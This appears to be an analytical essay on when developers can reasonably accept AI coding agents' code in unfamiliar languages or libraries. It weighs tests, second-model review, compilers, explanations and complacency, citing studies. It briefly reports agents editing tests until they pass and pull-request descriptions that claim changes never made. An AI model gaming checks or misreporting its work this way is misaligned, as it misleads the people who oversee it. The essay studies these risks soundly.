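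The agent's record is a bigger obstacle. A patient can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, and they will usually know of his work on hearts. A developer can ask colleagues about an agent, but they may have used it only with popular Python libraries, or used a version built on an older model. Its record with the library she is using is often unknown. Hardwig might reply that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. That is a good reason for her to prefer the agent's Go code to her own, but she could also ask a Go programmer or decide not to ship the code.

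Code can also pass through several approvals without anyone checking it. The developer approves it because the agent's summary is reassuring, a reviewer approves it because the developer did, and a manager releases it because two people have approved it. If the agent never tested how the code handles a server that doesn't respond, none of them has any evidence on that point.

People need only a good record to trust a calculator, and don't suppose that it has reasons for its answers. This is probably a better account of trust in software than Hardwig's, but it doesn't solve the problem. A calculator does the same operation in the same way each time, so its record on some sums is good evidence about others. An agent's record with Python's most popular libraries is much weaker evidence about a library that only one company uses.

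### Whether the developer has a choice

The phrase "trust by necessity" suggests that the developer had no alternative. Often she had several, each with a price.

The quickest check is usually to read the documentation. The newcomer's two-hour check wasn't worth the time in the 40-hour example, but a shorter one could be. Spending ten minutes on the documentation for the main function in the change would prevent an average of 12 minutes of loss if it caught one defect in ten. For `http.Get`, ten minutes could be enough to find the missing time limit, provided she thought to ask what happens when a server doesn't answer. So checking nothing can be a mistake even when a developer has good reason to skip a full review.

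In the example, asking a colleague is worth the time once L exceeds 37.5 hours. If nobody nearby knows the library, a check will take longer, but a longer check may also be justified. With L at 400 hours, the newcomer could justify spending up to 16 hours on an outside expert. Hardwig would add that she would still be dependent, now on the expert. However, the expert's knowledge of the library is easier to establish than the agent's.

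She may also be able to have the agent write the program in a language she knows. Suppose the newcomer to Go is an expert in Python, and the agent is equally reliable in both. When L is 400 hours and she checks the code herself, she loses 4.5 hours on average with Python, compared with 16 with Go. Python is then the better choice unless its other drawbacks, such as slower performance or a second language for the team to maintain, amount to more than 11.5 hours. If she can ask a Go expert instead of checking the Go herself, Python's advantage shrinks to one hour.

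Sometimes the alternatives are unavailable. A developer who has to repair an existing Go service can't choose Python, and if the service is down at night there may be nobody to ask. Checking the repair also prolongs the outage. If each hour of downtime does as much damage as 20 hours of lost work, a two-hour check is equivalent to losing 42 hours of work, two for the check itself and 40 for the downtime. In that situation, it can be right to accept the agent's repair and review it properly the next morning.

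A team can also create the need to accept code it cannot judge. If nobody on the team can read Rust, but the team picks it for a new program because an agent writes it well, the team will in a sense have to approve each later change without being able to judge it. The decision to examine is then the choice of language, which the team made while it still had alternatives.

Refusing an agent's help also means giving up productivity. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from agents and the most difficulty reviewing the agents' output. The developers least able to check the code would therefore lose the most by rejecting it.

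### How likely a defect is

The hardest quantity to estimate is q. A developer's unfamiliarity with a language lowers H and raises c, but it doesn't change how often the agent makes mistakes. That depends more on how much the model learned about the language or library in training and on what the agent can look up or test. Go may be easy for the agent even when it is new to the developer, because there is a great deal of public Go code, but a little-used library may be new to both.

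Suppose a developer knows equally little about ordinary Go code and code that uses an obscure library, but q is 0.02 for the first and 0.10 for the second. L is 40 hours and the other figures are as before. For the Go code, asking an expert saves 0.64 hours and takes 1.5, so accepting it unchecked is reasonable. For the obscure library, asking saves 3.2 hours, so it is clearly worthwhile.

An experienced Python programmer may be more wary of an agent's Go than of its Python, even when the Python calls an obscure library and is more likely to be wrong.

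Benchmark scores don't provide a value for q. SWE-bench Verified covers only public Python projects, so even a very high score on it is weak evidence about an agent's work in Go or on a company's private code. A benchmark's failure rate also differs from q because it includes some failures that would cause an obvious error in ordinary use, which the agent would then fix, and it can miss silent defects in solutions that pass.

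Developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 described where agents did well and where they had trouble. One thought agents needed little detail when a problem had a well-defined, standard solution. Another said they had more trouble with old company code because its many modules were "not generic", and a third had seen an agent refer to classes that didn't exist in the project. A fourth noticed agents starting to do "random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. These are impressions rather than error rates, and agents have improved a great deal since, but they may well still handle standard code better than private code.

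The model may have seen no examples of a private library in training. An agent can partly make up for this by reading the library's source code and trying out its functions, so q should be lower when it has access to them. But the source code doesn't always show how callers are supposed to use the library. A payments library might require callers to attach a unique number to each request so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. If only the engineers who wrote the library know this, the agent can't find it and the tests probably won't check it.

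Recent changes to a library cause a different problem, because the training data may contain many outdated examples. Some outdated code fails visibly. For example, NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, removed the name `np.float_` in version 2.0, so code that uses it stops with an error that an agent can read and correct.

Other version changes produce no error message. Since version 1.22, Go has given each pass through a `for` loop its own copy of the loop's variable, whereas earlier versions used one copy for all passes. A line in the project's settings decides which rule applies. If that line names an older version and the agent writes code for the newer rule, tasks that the loop starts in parallel may all work on the last item. The code still compiles and passes a test with only one item, and a newcomer who has read only current Go tutorials would expect it to work.

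Language models are known to recommend packages that don't exist, and earlier models did so often. Usually the installation fails, which exposes the mistake. But public package registries let almost anyone publish under an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. The installation then succeeds, and the code may be able to read whatever the developer can, including stored passwords.

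A newcomer has trouble noticing a package name that an agent invented, because she doesn't know the real ones. But she can check it without understanding any code, by looking up who published the package, how long it has existed and whether the documentation of a well-known project refers to it. Suppose this takes one minute and catches 80% of malicious packages, and that installing one wastes 400 hours. The check then saves time on average even if only one package in 19,000 is malicious. The developers in the study by Huang and colleagues who refused some of an agent's packages but left its code unread may have had their priorities about right.

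A developer or team can also estimate q from its own records if someone competent has reviewed the changes. Finding no defects in 30 changes is weak evidence that the agent is safe, because an expert who catches 80% of defects would have about a 5% chance of finding none even if 12% of the changes were faulty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 370 reviews that find no defects, all of similar work with the same library and the same model.

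The newcomer's own record is far weaker evidence. She catches only 30% of defects, so even if she found nothing wrong in 30 changes, the defect rate could, by the same standard, be about 32%. At that rate, with L at 40 hours, her two-hour check would save 3.8 hours and be well worth making. At a rate of 2%, it would save about 15 minutes. She can't tell from her 30 reviews which rate applies.

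## Tests, second agents and explanations as substitutes for expertise

A developer who can't judge an agent's code usually judges something else, such as a test result, a second agent's verdict or the first agent's explanation. A favourable result is worth something only if sound code produces it more often than faulty code does:

odds of a defect afterwards = odds before × P(favourable | faulty) / P(favourable | sound)

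If 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, and a check passes all 90 correct changes and half of the faulty ones, then 5 of the 95 changes that pass are faulty, or about 5.3%. If the agent's summary sounds equally confident about correct and faulty code, its tone doesn't change the original 10% chance of a defect.

How well a check catches faulty changes depends largely on whether it is independent of the agent's mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly assumes that Go's default HTTP client has a timeout. It will not set one, test the code against a server that never responds, or mention the problem in its summary. The developer then sees clean-looking code, passing tests and a reassuring summary, all based on the same false assumption.

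### Running the program and its tests

A passing test is good evidence that code isn't completely broken, but weak evidence about how it handles rare conditions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), agents wrote 69 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and 48 versions passed all 200 randomly chosen test cases. On a further million cases, 21 of the 48 failed at least once, and 18 of those failed between 100 and 1,000 times.

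A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Exposing its fault with 95% probability would take about 7,500 random tests. Someone who suspected the fault could expose it with one well-chosen test.

Someone also has to know what the right result is. When an agent writes the tests, it also supplies the expected results, so the same misunderstanding can appear in the code and the tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example from Java, where comparing a `String` with a `StringBuilder` (another kind of text object) returns false even if both hold the same characters. Faulty code may therefore report that two identical texts differ, and a test generated from that code can record "different" as the correct answer and pass.

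In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write tests for faulty Python functions that models had produced earlier. The tests exposed about 14% of the faults when the request for them followed the faulty code in the same conversation, and about 25% when the model saw only the task description in a fresh session. Models that saw both the description and the code did hardly better than models that saw only the code, which suggests that they mostly assumed the code's behaviour was correct.

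Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their own tests didn't close the gap. For Claude Haiku 4.5, verification questions raised the number of tests from 4,374 to 7,789, but the larger set found fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, didn't explain the difference, since it averaged at least 95% for every model in both workflows. A developer who looked only at coverage would have found either set of tests reassuring.

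If 10% of changes are faulty and sound ones always pass, a change that passes tests that catch 14% of faults still has an 8.7% chance of being faulty. If the tests catch 25% of faults, the chance is 7.7%. Both catch rates are probably lower than in ordinary use, because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to expose and none of the five models was among the strongest available. But faults that are hard to expose are also the ones likely to remain after an agent has fixed the obvious failures.

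A stronger model may not remove the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models generated tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Models that reason before answering tended to write more tests that counted the buggy behavior as correct, although they also wrote more useful tests when given the corrected code.

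Agents commonly edit code until its tests pass, and some edit the tests as well. Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, because the agent would have kept going until they passed. Tests that people wrote before the change are better evidence if the agent hasn't altered them, but they mostly cover what the program already did. A newcomer can check the code independently, without reading it, by comparing its output with a result she knows is correct, such as yesterday's published exchange rate. Even with such a check, test results don't guarantee that the code is correct, though some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated them as guarantees.

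### What a compiler rules out

A compiler applies the same rules whoever wrote the code, so an agent's misunderstandings don't affect its checks. Rust's rules are unusually strict. Two tasks that write to the same map at once can crash a Go program under heavy use, but Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that allows this without a lock. It also rejects code that uses memory after releasing it. A Rust function that can fail usually returns a `Result`, which the calling code must unpack to use the value inside. A call to a function that doesn't exist stops a Rust program from compiling, whereas in Python it causes an error only when the program reaches that line.

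A newcomer gets all of this protection without understanding the code. Optional type checkers, which look for mismatched kinds of data, provide some of the same protection for Python and JavaScript.

Even in Rust, the exchange-rate program could wait forever, because the asynchronous client in reqwest, a popular library for web requests, has no overall time limit by default. An agent can also get code to compile without solving the underlying problem. For example, calling `unwrap` on a `Result` makes the program halt if there was an error, and an `unsafe` block permits operations whose safety the compiler can't check.

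Strict language rules did not prevent a geometry mistake in the missile program. One of the program's conditions tests whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in Rust, Python and Pascal. The Rust versions failed only on the two conditions involving such circles, while the others also failed on other conditions. This difference may reflect Rust's strictness or just the small number of programs.

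In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and Vieira (2026) examined 86,726 programs with compilation or runtime errors, which seven models had written in four compiled languages. They observed that the generated code often omitted basic checks on input or memory safety. Rust prevents many memory-safety errors, but it doesn't stop a program from accepting a negative payment unless the programmer has written that rule into the code.

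Rust's strictness also doesn't guarantee that an agent writes better code in it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models attempted contest-style problems in five languages, and 36.2% of the Rust solutions were fully correct, compared with 42.6% of the Python solutions. The Rust failures could include programs that didn't compile, which would never have reached a user, so the figures don't show which language leaves more silent defects.

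### When two agents agree

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

In an invented example, a developer asks two agents the same yes-or-no question about a library, and each is wrong 10% of the time. In the first column of figures, their errors are independent. In the second column, the second agent repeats 60% of the first agent's mistakes but is still wrong 10% of the time overall.

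| | Independent errors | 60% repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If two agents make mistakes independently, their agreement cuts the chance of error from 10% to about 1%. If they share some mistakes, the chance falls only to 6.5%, because 6 of every 92 answers they agree on are wrong. Disagreement is more informative. In both cases, the first agent is wrong half the time when the two disagree, so the developer should raise her estimate that it has made a mistake from 10% to 50%. She can't tell from the disagreement which agent is right, but she now has a specific question to ask a colleague.

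Different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on the other, compared with 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

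This 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, while the 60% in the example is how often the second model fails when the first one does. The matching rate can't by itself justify the 6.5%, but it does show that a shared answer is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

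Results for code are similar. Across 224 problems, Nogueira and colleagues found that 65.9% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8%, so agreement is least useful where silent defects are most likely. A majority vote of five programs raised the average share that were fully correct from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

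Ron and colleagues counted 429 inputs on which at least two versions of the missile program failed together, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of versions from different agents in which both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different programming language didn't prevent this. Majority votes of three versions still reduced average failures per million from 387 to 131, so a partly independent check can be worth having.

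Code review is closer to what developers do than voting is. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer could read the code but not run it, and returned a final version.

| Writer and reviewer | Faulty programs repaired | Working programs broken |
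|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

A fault therefore survived Claude's review of Codex's code 21% of the time and Codex's review of Claude's code 70% of the time, though the second figure is based on ten programs. At least one of Codex's failures was only a formatting problem, which would be easier to fix than a misunderstanding. The stronger model was the useful reviewer here, and the weaker one did more harm than good. A developer who can't read the code may be unable to tell whether her reviewer is the stronger or the weaker model, particularly when neither agent has a known record with the library.

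*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students' reliance on AI, describes a student who was stuck and short of time and turned to a different model to check an answer. The models "kept giving similar answers", which didn't help. If the program had seemed to work, the student might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

### Asking the agent to check itself

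Reviewing its own code helped Codex but left Claude's total unchanged. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done more checking while writing. It took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for Codex, so its code may have had fewer errors left to find. Telling an agent to check its work probably helps most with slips, which it can notice on rereading, and least with a false assumption about a library, which it will still make during the review.

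Starting a new conversation removes the agent's earlier reasoning but not what the model learned in training. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews in a fresh session weren't significantly better than reviews in the original one. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, they found 56.7%.

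The gain may have come from the other model's ability rather than its independence, since two reviews by that model did about as well as the mixed pair. Song lacked raw outputs for the same-model reviews, so this comparison is tentative. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors.

Self-review can also produce false alarms. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models often judged that correct code failed its requirements. A developer who asks "are you sure?" may therefore get an apology and a needless change. It helps her more if the agent names an input on which the code fails, because she can run the code on that input and rely less on the agent's judgment.

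### Plans, explanations and tone

A plan describes what the agent intends to do, often in terms of the task, which the developer understands. If the plan is to fetch exchange rates daily and she needs them hourly, she can catch the mistake without knowing any Go. But a plan to "fetch the rates and handle network errors" would look fine to her whether or not the code sets a time limit.

Explanations make people more willing to agree with an AI. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real changes to Python code with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject them. Trust and agreement were lowest when the AI gave no reasons. Agreement was highest, at 89%, when the AI included review comments. Adding explanations beside the relevant lines produced the most trust but somewhat less agreement,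 perhaps because more detail gave people more to question. These agreement rates don't show whether participants were right to accept the AI's recommendations.

Kaufman and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people judge AI-written assertions. Some assertions came with a comment describing what they checked, and some of those comments were wrong, incomplete or too strong. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Poor comments reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones, yet they raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. The participants could read Python and could see the assertion. A newcomer is less likely to notice when a comment doesn't match the code.

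Expertise may not stop programmers from being influenced by comments in AI-generated code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which comments in AI-generated JavaScript affected how closely participants' own solutions resembled that code, regardless of their development expertise. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites evidence that even incorrect explanations increase reliance. That study warned its participants to distrust the AI and gave them incentives to do so, which suggests its designers expected a strong effect.

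An agent's confident tone is even weaker evidence that its answer is correct. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 76% of respondents had received confident but outdated answers from AI, and 71% had received code with correct syntax but faulty logic. Respondents who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported more subtle bugs in code they had accepted (a correlation of 0.66). These findings rely on respondents' recollections, but they fit the simple explanation that a model can write equally fluently about current and outdated functions.

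Agents' descriptions of their changes are usually accurate. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) studied 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes with a description) from five agents and flagged 1.7% as clearly inconsistent with the code. The automatic score it used missed 45% of the mismatches that people identified in a test sample, so the true rate may be higher. Among the inconsistent descriptions examined by hand, 45% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made and 22% left out significant ones. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally matched their edits, at least as closely as people's descriptions matched theirs.

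An explanation can match the edits and still not reveal a bug, though. "Retries the payment if the request fails" can accurately describe code that charges a customer twice. A correct list of changes wouldn't mention a missing time limit, because leaving it out isn't an edit. These comparisons also cover only what the agent changed, and its stated reasons for the changes are harder to verify because the finished code doesn't record them.

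### Documentation, colleagues and a ranking

Official documentation comes from the library's maintainers and is independent of the agent's mistake, provided the developer reads it herself instead of asking the agent about it. The documentation can be incomplete or describe a different version of the library.

A colleague who knows the library can point out a missing setting that the developer would never have looked up. In his work on formal code inspections in the 1970s, Michael Fagan reported that expert readers found most errors before testing began, and up to 80% in some cases, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). Those inspections used trained moderators, assigned roles and meetings, so an ordinary review probably catches fewer errors.

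A colleague's approval is less reliable if she has relied on the agent's summary or doesn't know the library. In the survey that Kerner describes, 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Expert review is uncommon in some fields. Only 2% of the scientists' accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed mentioned review by another person, and 3% mentioned automated tests.

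No study has compared all of these substitutes on the same faults, so the order below is a judgement. It ranks them by how much a favourable result should reassure someone who can't read the code well and is worried about a silent defect in an unfamiliar library.

| | Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Independent of the agent's mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colleague who knows the library and reads the change | Wrong functions, unsafe defaults, missing steps | Faults outside her experience | Yes |
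| 2 | Official documentation | False assumptions about a function | Anything the developer doesn't look up | Yes |
| 3 | Tests with expected results from people | Wrong results on the inputs tried | Other inputs and conditions | Mostly |
| 4 | Review by a different, capable model | Faults peculiar to the first model | Misunderstandings that models share | Partly |
| 5 | Compiler or type checker | Every fault of certain kinds | Wrong behaviour in valid code | Yes |
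| 6 | Tests the agent wrote | Crashes and obvious failures | The agent's own misunderstandings | Slightly |
| 7 | The agent's review of itself | Slips | False assumptions | Slightly |
| 8 | The agent's plan or explanation | Misunderstandings of the task | Faults in how the code works | No |
| 9 | Confident tone | Nothing | Everything | No |

The compiler ranks fifth only because the developer normally sees code that already compiles and many silent defects break none of its rules. It is more reliable than any colleague at catching the faults that Rust excludes.

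Several favourable results are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose two checks each catch 25% of faults and never reject sound code. Passing the first lowers a 10% chance of a defect to 7.7%. Passing the second lowers it further, to 5.9%, if the checks work independently, but leaves it at 7.7% if they catch the same faults. Passing tests, a clean self-review and a clear explanation that all come from one agent are likely to be much closer to the second case.

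## From occasional deference to reliance for a whole project

A developer who accepts a single unfamiliar library call in a program she wrote herself relies on the agent less than one who ships a whole service in a language he can't read. The rule for deciding whether to accept a single change treats each acceptance separately, so it is of little help in the second case. His later changes build on earlier ones that nobody has checked, and he may never learn enough to judge any of them.

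### Four measures of reliance

Suppose a Python developer runs an online shop whose code she knows well. She could have an agent add one call to an unfamiliar library that shrinks customers' photos, or have it write a new service for taking orders entirely in Rust, which she doesn't know.

| | One library call | A whole service in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| How much code does it affect? | A few lines | All of the service |
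| Can she judge the surrounding code? | Yes | No, she can only try out the service |
| Can she undo it? | Yes, by removing the call | Easily at first, but not once it holds customers' orders |
| Who could repair it without the agent? | She or another Python programmer | A Rust programmer, who would first have to learn how the service works |

The surrounding code can limit the damage from a fault. She can write code around the photo call that checks that the new picture is smaller and keeps the original if anything goes wrong. In the Rust service, she can't judge the code that should catch a failure either.

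She may not be able to fully undo a change if she waits too long. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of a program, lets her remove either piece of code in a minute. But if the order service has recorded wrong prices for six months, restoring the old code won't correct those records.

The measures can also give conflicting results. A call that encrypts customers' addresses may take up one line, but if it encrypts them badly, she can't take back data that an attacker has already copied. *Comprehension debt* is a common name for the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that one opaque but critical component can create a large debt, while people who delegate heavily can keep theirs small by testing, explaining and maintaining what they accept. The amount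 of code is therefore probably the least informative of the four measures.

The distinction is also less clear when several people share a program. If a colleague knows Rust and has read the order service, the team doesn't rely wholly on the agent, even though the service's author does. A team of Python experts can also own a large Python program that none of them has read. They are better off than a team that can't read Rust because they need only time to catch up, though they may not have that time during an outage.

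### Less supervision after success

Most developers don't decide in advance to rely on an agent for everything. They may start by asking it for a library call, find that the call works, and give the agent a larger task next time. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues weakly suggested that people also catch fewer silent defects just after the agent has produced correct code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quantifies the earlier finding that experienced Claude Code users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the work that follows a request), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

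Intervening only when something goes wrong can be a sensible way to supervise an agent, but the developer has to know enough to correct it. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and a developer who doesn't know Rust can offer few corrections. Anthropic didn't analyze familiar and unfamiliar languages separately.

The rise in automatic approval is an imperfect measure of growing trust. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have turned on automatic approval because they disliked the default. Those who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

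Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some of the reasons for changing the default. Users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

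The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they judged commands rather than code quality. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline is what one would expect from research on complacency when nearly every request is harmless.

Code review also seems to be getting laxer, but agents may not be the cause. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites evidence that reviewers approve more and comment less as they see more pull requests from agents. Awan (2026) tested this more carefully in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, following 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they adopted agents and comparing them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

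Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Coding effort remained stable among developers who adopted agents. All three measures of testing improved slightly, and pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%. Awan found no evidence that developers reduced their productive effort when they worked with agents.

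This is the best evidence against the idea that using agents makes developers careless in general. It also shows that a study without a comparison group could wrongly attribute to agents a trend that was happening anyway. It is less informative about wholesale reliance, because project records can't show how well a developer understands the code. An agent can also write longer descriptions and more tests, and the comparison developers may have used AI in ways that left no trace in their repositories. The study measured general habits, so it doesn't rule out that developers check less in languages they don't know.

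### Code that nobody understands

According to *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), Jason Gorman introduced the term "comprehension debt" and argued that teams eventually have to gain the missing understanding when they debug or change the code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a team's accumulated loss of shared understanding. Developers who write code by hand, even messy code, have to work out part of how it functions, but they can accept an agent's code without doing so.

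*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that teams sometimes knowingly accepted working code before they could explain it or maintain it safely. Some then handed repairs back to an agent because, as one practitioner put it, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it." Each such repair can add more code that nobody has read, which makes the next repair harder to do without the agent.

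*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much understanding people lose when they write code with AI. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both methods, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. Participants didn't know this test was coming.

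Participants were 20% faster with code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who had relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. The tasks involved single methods in a language participants knew, and the test came soon after they had finished. The gap could be wider for a whole service in an unknown language, but the experiment can't show by how much.

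People may understand their own code less well when they use an agent than when they use a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed practitioners' writing and found that some saw cognitive debt as an old bad habit that AI amplifies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code others had written with AI than code written without it, which suggests that AI-assisted code needn't be harder to maintain. But a Python developer still has to learn some Rust before she can read even well-organized Rust code.

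### Learning a library with AI

A developer who keeps accepting an AI agent's code in an unfamiliar library might still learn the library. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

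After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. First they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. All had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce a complete solution if they asked. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers also told them to work as fast as they could.

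The quiz had 14 questions on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio, and nobody could use AI to answer them. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, participants who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

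Participants with AI took about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for those without it, which was not a significant difference. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The groups differed most on debugging questions and least on reading code. Participants without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors could teach them how Trio works. For example, Python warns when a program creates an asynchronous operation but never waits for it to run. Shen and Tamkin think solving such problems without help taught participants to debug, though they didn't test this separately.

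Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 participants who had AI into six patterns of AI use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
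| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took no longer. Those who had the AI write everything were the fastest but learned much less. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

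These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. People who were already better at asynchronous programming may have been more likely to ask about concepts, so the table can't show that a delegator would have scored 65% by asking better questions. The comparison between people with and without AI is much stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to those groups.

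The experiment lasted about an hour and measured knowledge immediately afterwards. Participants earned a flat fee and had no reason to expect to use Trio again. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. People without AI scored higher at every experience level. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because an agent requires even less of the user. In their study, 21 of the 25 people with usable recordings asked the AI to explain something, but many developers with a deadline might not ask for explanations.

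Learning less about Trio hardly matters for a developer who uses it once. If she builds a whole program on it, she will have to judge many more uses of Trio with the skills that suffered most here, so occasional deference can lead to more deference.

### Whether the skill forms later

Programming students showed a similar trade-off. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 0.89 out of 1 on a coding assessment, compared with 0.69 for 26 students without it. But the students with AI remembered less when tested immediately afterward (0.41 compared with 0.53) and 48 hours later (0.39 compared with 0.52). They had learned less to begin with, rather than forgetting faster.

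*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied learning in a task where prior knowledge mattered little. The 124 participants arranged six objects in an order that satisfied five rules. They solved some puzzles alone, then practised for 20 minutes, then worked alone again. During practice, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object.

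All three groups improved, but people who could easily get help improved least. Their score rose by 1.32 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people whose help was harder to get and 1.95 for people with no help. The difference between the groups with easy help and no help met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. That difference came from speed, since all three groups were about equally accurate at the end.

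How often people asked for help didn't predict how much they learned once the researchers controlled for initial ability and independent effort. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking learned more. This suggests that developers would learn more by trying to work out a Rust error before handing it to the agent, although findings about reasoning puzzles may not apply to programming.

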